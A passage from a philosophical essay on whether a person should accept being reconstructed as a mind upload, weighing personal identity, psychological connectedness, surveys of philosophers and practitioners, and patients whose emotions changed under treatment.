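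Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Bykvist says that he and many other people don't care about that kind of discovery. Even if Carol does care, she can make the discovery only if she survives the procedure.

### Why the upload's approval settles little

Carol could wait for other people to go first and ask them how they like it. Paul doubts that the vampires' advice is worth much, because they now have the preferences of vampires. But Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rely on testimony when deciding whether to become a mother. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. A mother's gladness that she has her son doesn't show that a childless life would have been worse for her. Similarly,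 an upload might be attached to its new feelings even if Carol would have been better off with her old ones. People who had been through the desire machine would also approve of their new lives.

A reconstruction's testimony is also weak in a way the vampires' isn't, because its builders designed it to say what Carol would say. If she usually makes the best of things, it will say that it is glad, whatever it feels, if it feels anything. One specialist surveyed in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) made a similar point about emulations. A faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still express enthusiasm, and an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably express discomfort, so an emulation's complaints would be no better as evidence than its praise.

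Unexpected reports would be more informative. If reconstructions of a thousand contented people all began to complain about the same strange feeling, Carol would have good reason to refuse. But those reconstructions would no longer behave like the originals.

### Survival, attachment and a good life

Carol might refuse because she thinks she wouldn't survive, because something she values would be lost, or because the new life would be bad. These are separate worries. She could survive and still lose something she valued, as people do when they lose their sense of smell. The new life could also be good even if she didn't survive, just as a stranger could live happily in her house after her death.

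Chalmers finds the question of survival very puzzling. If technicians uploaded him without harming his brain, it would be natural to say that he was still the man in the body and that the upload was a copy. But then it is hard to see why destroying his brain would turn the copy into him. If they instead replaced 1% of his brain each month for 100 months, it is hard to believe that he would die in any particular month, so he would seem to survive the whole process. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that it can be rational to believe that people survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Anyone who agrees should be pessimistic about reconstruction from records, which has no gradual stages.

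The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival in the strict sense isn't what matters. If surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies, and both of the resulting people had his memories and character, they couldn't both be him, since they would be two people. But this seems less bad for him than death, since he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees and includes memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and traits of character.

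Suppose a successor has all of Carol's memories, beliefs and skills, but different desires and emotional tendencies. Suppose also that the first group accounts for 60 of Carol's 100 psychological connections from one day to the next, and the second for 40. If all 40 change overnight, 60% of the connections remain. Parfit called two people at different times *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many connections as hold from day to day in an ordinary life. The successor meets this standard, though nobody can really count connections, and Carol might give more weight to love than to factual knowledge. *Eigenism* (2026) suggests that if identity comes in degrees, rational concern might too. Carol could then care about this successor, but less than she cares about her ordinary future.

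Parfit also described a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke. He tells her that if he later asks her to revoke it, she should regard the man asking as someone else. The older man will remember everything the younger one did. Many people sympathise with the younger man without thinking he will literally die, and Carol could feel the same about a successor with her memories and different desires.

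Torekp's upload is a harder case, because it pursues everything Carol pursued. A functionalist can say that all 100 connections are intact. Someone who thinks love is partly how it feels will say that 40 have been replaced by imitations. Parfit's theory can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't specify when two desires are the same.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a view that personal identity depends on lasting memories and personality traits, while moods and the effects of hormones are temporary. This is a good reason to think that Carol would survive a change of mood, but her lifelong way of loving people is hardly a mood. Her strongest reason to refuse is that she values loving people this way. She can refuse for this reason even if she expects to survive and doesn't know whether the new feelings would be worse.

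Whether life as an upload would be good depends on many things besides its feelings. McKenzie and colleagues mention the risk that someone else would control the computer and might not care about the upload's interests. A person could refuse because of that risk alone, even if she were sure that an emulation would feel exactly as she does.

### New senses and lost ones

A promise that uploading would keep everything the same sounded like a wasted opportunity to the commenter who had learned echolocation to find out how it felt. An upload could see in every direction at once, or look at an object from several places at the same time. The commenter would be a little sad to lose echolocation, but expected to be able to relearn it. Torekp answered that gaining new kinds of experience is "cool", and that only losing the old ones is a worry.

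They disagree less than they seem to. The commenter would prefer to start as a plain copy and then add the new senses personally, "from the inside". This order is sensible because someone who adds one sense at a time can decide whether to keep it before adding the next. Chalmers similarly thinks a person could survive a complete change of mental architecture if it happened gradually, with reasonable psychological continuity between stages. A reconstruction changes everything at once, so Carol cannot stop halfway.

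Gains and losses aren't always easy to separate, though. Someone who could see in every direction might lose the pleasure of turning a corner and finding a view. Emotions probably affect one another even more. If an upload gained an emotion stronger than love, it might still be able to love but seldom be moved by love. Torekp's distinction works best for additions that leave the old feelings as important as they were.

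People may also prefer their present feelings simply because they are used to them. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, many chose to stay in it. Similarly, if Carol learned that engineers had secretly replaced her with a reconstruction when she was ten, she might refuse to go back to human feelings. This suggests that her present reluctance to change is poor evidence that human feelings are better. It doesn't make her refusal unreasonable, because people can reasonably be attached to what they have.

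### What surveys and patients can show

Philosophers are divided about survival. Chalmers reports that the 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is survival, and 31% that it is death. Among those who thought that identity depends on psychology, 67% favoured survival and 22% death. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which slightly more respondents considered teletransportation death (40.1%) than survival (35.2%). That survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which about 54% considered death and 27% survival. The results show that informed people disagree, as Agar's wager requires, but they can't show who is right.

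People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful. In a 2025 questionnaire, McKenzie and colleagues asked 46 researchers and other practitioners whether an optimal whole brain emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience. Of the 22 who replied, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The sample is small, and people who doubt that preserved brains have a future are unlikely to choose this career. The question also combined revival with continuity of experience. It assumed the best possible emulation, so the answers don't cover reconstructions.

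Other people have mixed feelings. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) asked young people in China to imagine several futures and got usable answers from about 400 of them. Feelings about digital immortality were 38.5% negative, 33.7% neutral or uncertain and 27.8% positive. Feelings about physical immortality were 67.2% negative, so dislike of uploading may partly be dislike of living forever. Wording can also affect the answers. In the story in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, tiny robots replace a man's neurons and he "wakes up inside the computer", which tells readers that he survives before they say whether they approve.

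None of these surveys asked whether people would accept an upload that behaved as they do but felt different. Patients whose feelings have changed provide more direct evidence. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in his brain. The current let him move well but made him manic. Without it, he was calm and clear-headed but confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose while the current was off, and he chose to have it on, though this meant living in a psychiatric hospital. Mania can't explain his choice, since he wasn't manic when he made it. He also knew both conditions from experience, which Carol can't, and his alternative was severe disability.

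Antidepressants are a milder example. Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 people taking them for depression, and 46% reported that their emotions felt blunted. Depression can cause the same numbness, so the survey can't show how much of it was due to the drugs. It does suggest that people can lose some emotional range, notice the loss and still regard themselves as the same person. But these patients could report the change, and many could stop taking the drug under a doctor's supervision to find out whether the old feelings came back. Carol's reconstruction would report no change, and she couldn't go back once her brain was gone.
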